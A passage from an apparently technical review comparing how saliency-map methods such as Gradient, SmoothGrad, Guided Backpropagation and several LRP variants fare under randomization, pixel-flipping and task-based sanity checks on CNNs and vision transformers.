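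*Playing the network backward* extends the comparison to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 565 photographs. In its version of pixel flipping, lower scores are better. Gradient scored 8.08, SmoothGrad 7.02, LRP-γ 6.64, and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, 6.43. These methods had been tuned to match object outlines, not to do well on pixel flipping. LRP's advantage over plain gradients therefore isn't limited to convolutional networks, although SmoothGrad closes much of the gap.

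### Tasks with a known answer

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* criticizes the choice of images in the 2018 experiments. An MNIST picture contains a digit and nothing else. If an untrained network passes on a reasonable representation of the picture, correct maps of the untrained and trained networks may both highlight the digit and so look alike, even if the method depends fully on the model. Many ImageNet photographs raise the same difficulty because they show a single, centred object.

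Yona and Greenfeld express this in terms of causal inference. The task that a network learns is a common cause, because it determines both the trained model and the images on which the evaluator computes maps. To isolate the model's effect, the evaluator should consider several tasks and weight each one by how likely it is given the image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

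Here $S$ is the attribution map, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained model. If only natural tasks count, this reduces to the 2018 test.

In their simplest experiment, they deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from an untrained network's, whereas the difference for ordinary digit recognition was close to zero. If both tasks are equally likely beforehand, an intact digit is twice as likely to come from ordinary MNIST, so the weights in the formula are two thirds and one third. The overall effect is then nonzero, at about a third of the difference on the new task.

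In another experiment, a rectangle, a circle or nothing was added to each digit. One network was trained to identify the added shape, if any, and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and the untrained network's maps looked different from both.

They also built an ImageNet version from pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One photograph in each pair belonged to a fixed group of five classes, and its class was the label. A ResNet18 trained on this task reached about 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of an untrained network and of one with ordinary ImageNet training highlighted both pictures.

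Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass and that the test gives no reason to prefer Gradient. Because they designed the tasks, they knew which object a correct map should highlight, which is a major advantage over the MPRT. Their evidence is fairly limited, since it consists of example maps without similarity scores. It still shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, because one clear example is enough to establish that.

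Passing this test does not show that Guided Backpropagation responds to the upper layers. The networks that learned shapes and digits were trained separately, so their lower layers may have learned different features, and a method that depended only on those layers could still produce different maps. Guided Backpropagation can therefore pass this test and still fail Sixt and colleagues' comparison between two classes within one network.

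Task dependence also appears beyond these constructed examples. Binder and colleagues cite a 2021 study of image and text classification in which Kokhlikyan and others found that the same attribution method could get very different results when the model and task changed. A verdict on a method is therefore incomplete unless it states the task it came from.

### Newer methods and transformers

Papers from 2026 show that dependence on the upper layers is still a live issue. SplitLRP, one of the methods that *Hidden Monotonicity* introduces, rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks that have no negative weights. It then applies LRP to this pair. The rewriting uses the identity

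$$\max(a - b, 0) = \max(a, b) - b$$

and leaves the original output unchanged.

In the paper, replacing the weights in the last three layers of VGG16 with Gaussian noise hardly changed the order of the pixels in SplitLRP's maps, even though those layers determine the class. The new maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, and their edge directions, measured by HOG, had a correlation of about 0.99.

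*Hidden Monotonicity* attributes this to the very large gradients that build up when no weight is negative, which make changes in the last layers almost irrelevant. Sixt and colleagues' theorem about long chains of non-negative matrices suggests a related explanation. SplitLRP's maps responded somewhat more when it explained a deeper layer instead of the input. This fits both explanations, since the signal then passes back through fewer layers.

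SSIM gave a different impression, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56. A simple change of scale could produce this if the maps were not on a common scale. If one map is $a$ times another, and the small constants in the formula are negligible, their SSIM is

$$\left(\frac{2a}{1 + a^2}\right)^2$$

For $a = 2.4$, SSIM is 0.50, while the rank correlation stays at 1. A reader who looked only at SSIM could conclude that SplitLRP was moderately sensitive to the last layers. In the qZACH-ViT experiment, cosine similarity had the opposite effect and made a scrambled map look almost unchanged. Changing the order in which layers are randomized does not solve either problem.

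*Playing the network backward* reports results from the end of the cascade, where no trained convolutional or linear layers remain. On VGG-16, LRP-ε maps still had a rank correlation of 0.341 in absolute value with the originals. On ViT-B/16, a version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately reached 0.454, the highest of the methods compared. Binder and colleagues' argument that trained lower layers preserve structure cannot explain these correlations. Randomizing from the bottom up would not change them, because both orders end in the same state. The input is a more likely cause, since LRP scores depend on pixel values and activations as well as weights.

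The same version of LRP scored 6.97 in the pixel-flipping test on the transformer, clearly better than Gradient's 8.08. So the method that retained the most structure after randomization was better at finding influential pixels, as in Binder and colleagues' original comparison.

The paper also compares how the models route their explanations, and not just the maps. It represents the backward pass as a probability distribution $\Pi$ over paths $\zeta$ from the output towards the input, and measures the Hellinger distance between the distributions for two models $A$ and $B$:

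$$H(\Pi_A, \Pi_B) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no path in common. Suppose a pixel is connected to the output through two hidden units. If the trained model sends all the relevance through one unit and the random model sends it all through the other, the distance is 1, but the pixel receives the same total and the maps are identical.

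In the experiments, the distance likewise rose as soon as the first layer was random and then stayed near the level for fully random models, although some maps kept part of their structure. Across images, the correlation between this distance and the similarity of the maps was at most 0.19 in absolute value. The LRP calculation therefore depends on the weights, but adding up the paths into a map removes much of that dependence. This helps locate the problem, but it doesn't make the map more trustworthy, because a user sees only the map. *Playing the network backward* also concludes that the map still fails the randomization test.

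Hedström and colleagues tested their variants only on convolutional networks, so their rankings may not apply to transformers. ViT-B/16 uses smooth GELU units instead of ReLU, so its gradient does not jump in the way Balduzzi and colleagues described. The gradient may still vary quickly, but the Smooth MPRT could have a quite different amount of noise to remove. The Efficient MPRT has a more basic problem when a method assigns one score to each image patch. ViT-B/16 divides a picture into 196 patches, which leaves about two scores for each of the 100 bins, so the entropy would depend heavily on chance unless the evaluator used far fewer bins.

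### Protocol artefact or lenient repair

The changed verdicts could mean that the 2018 ranking was partly an artefact of the protocol, or that the revised tests are too lenient towards methods that ignore the upper layers. The evidence supports both interpretations, because they concern different claims.

The artefact explanation convincingly accounts for the lead of the gradient-based methods. Binder and colleagues proved that noise improves the score, and the Smooth MPRT showed the predicted effect in real maps. In separate occlusion tests, these methods were not especially good at identifying influential regions. A similarity curve that falls further is therefore not enough reason to choose Gradient over LRP.

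It is less convincing as a defence of Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z+, because most of the evidence for them comes from tests that a map can pass without explaining the choice of class. On a photograph with one main object, a map that always highlights the most prominent object will do well in an occlusion test, whichever class it is supposed to explain. The revised tests have the same weakness. SplitLRP would probably pass both bottom-up randomization and the Efficient MPRT, since its maps should still depend on the lower layers, even though they hardly depend on the layers that determine the predicted class.

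An occlusion test on photographs with two objects would be more informative. For a picture of a cat and a dog, an evaluator could compute a map for each class, cover the regions that each map ranks highest, and measure how much the score for that class falls relative to the other. If a map highlighted both animals equally, about half of the covered regions would be on the wrong one. Like Sixt and colleagues' comparison between classes, this test needs no randomization, and it also checks whether the highlighted regions affect the scores.

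Until such results exist, the choice of method should depend on the question. Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z+ are more defensible than the 2018 ranking suggested when the goal is to find where a network detects relevant features in a simple scene, but they remain a poor choice for explaining why it preferred one class to another. LRP-ε does not share LRP-z+'s convergence problem, so users should check which propagation rule is used rather than accept or reject LRP as a whole.
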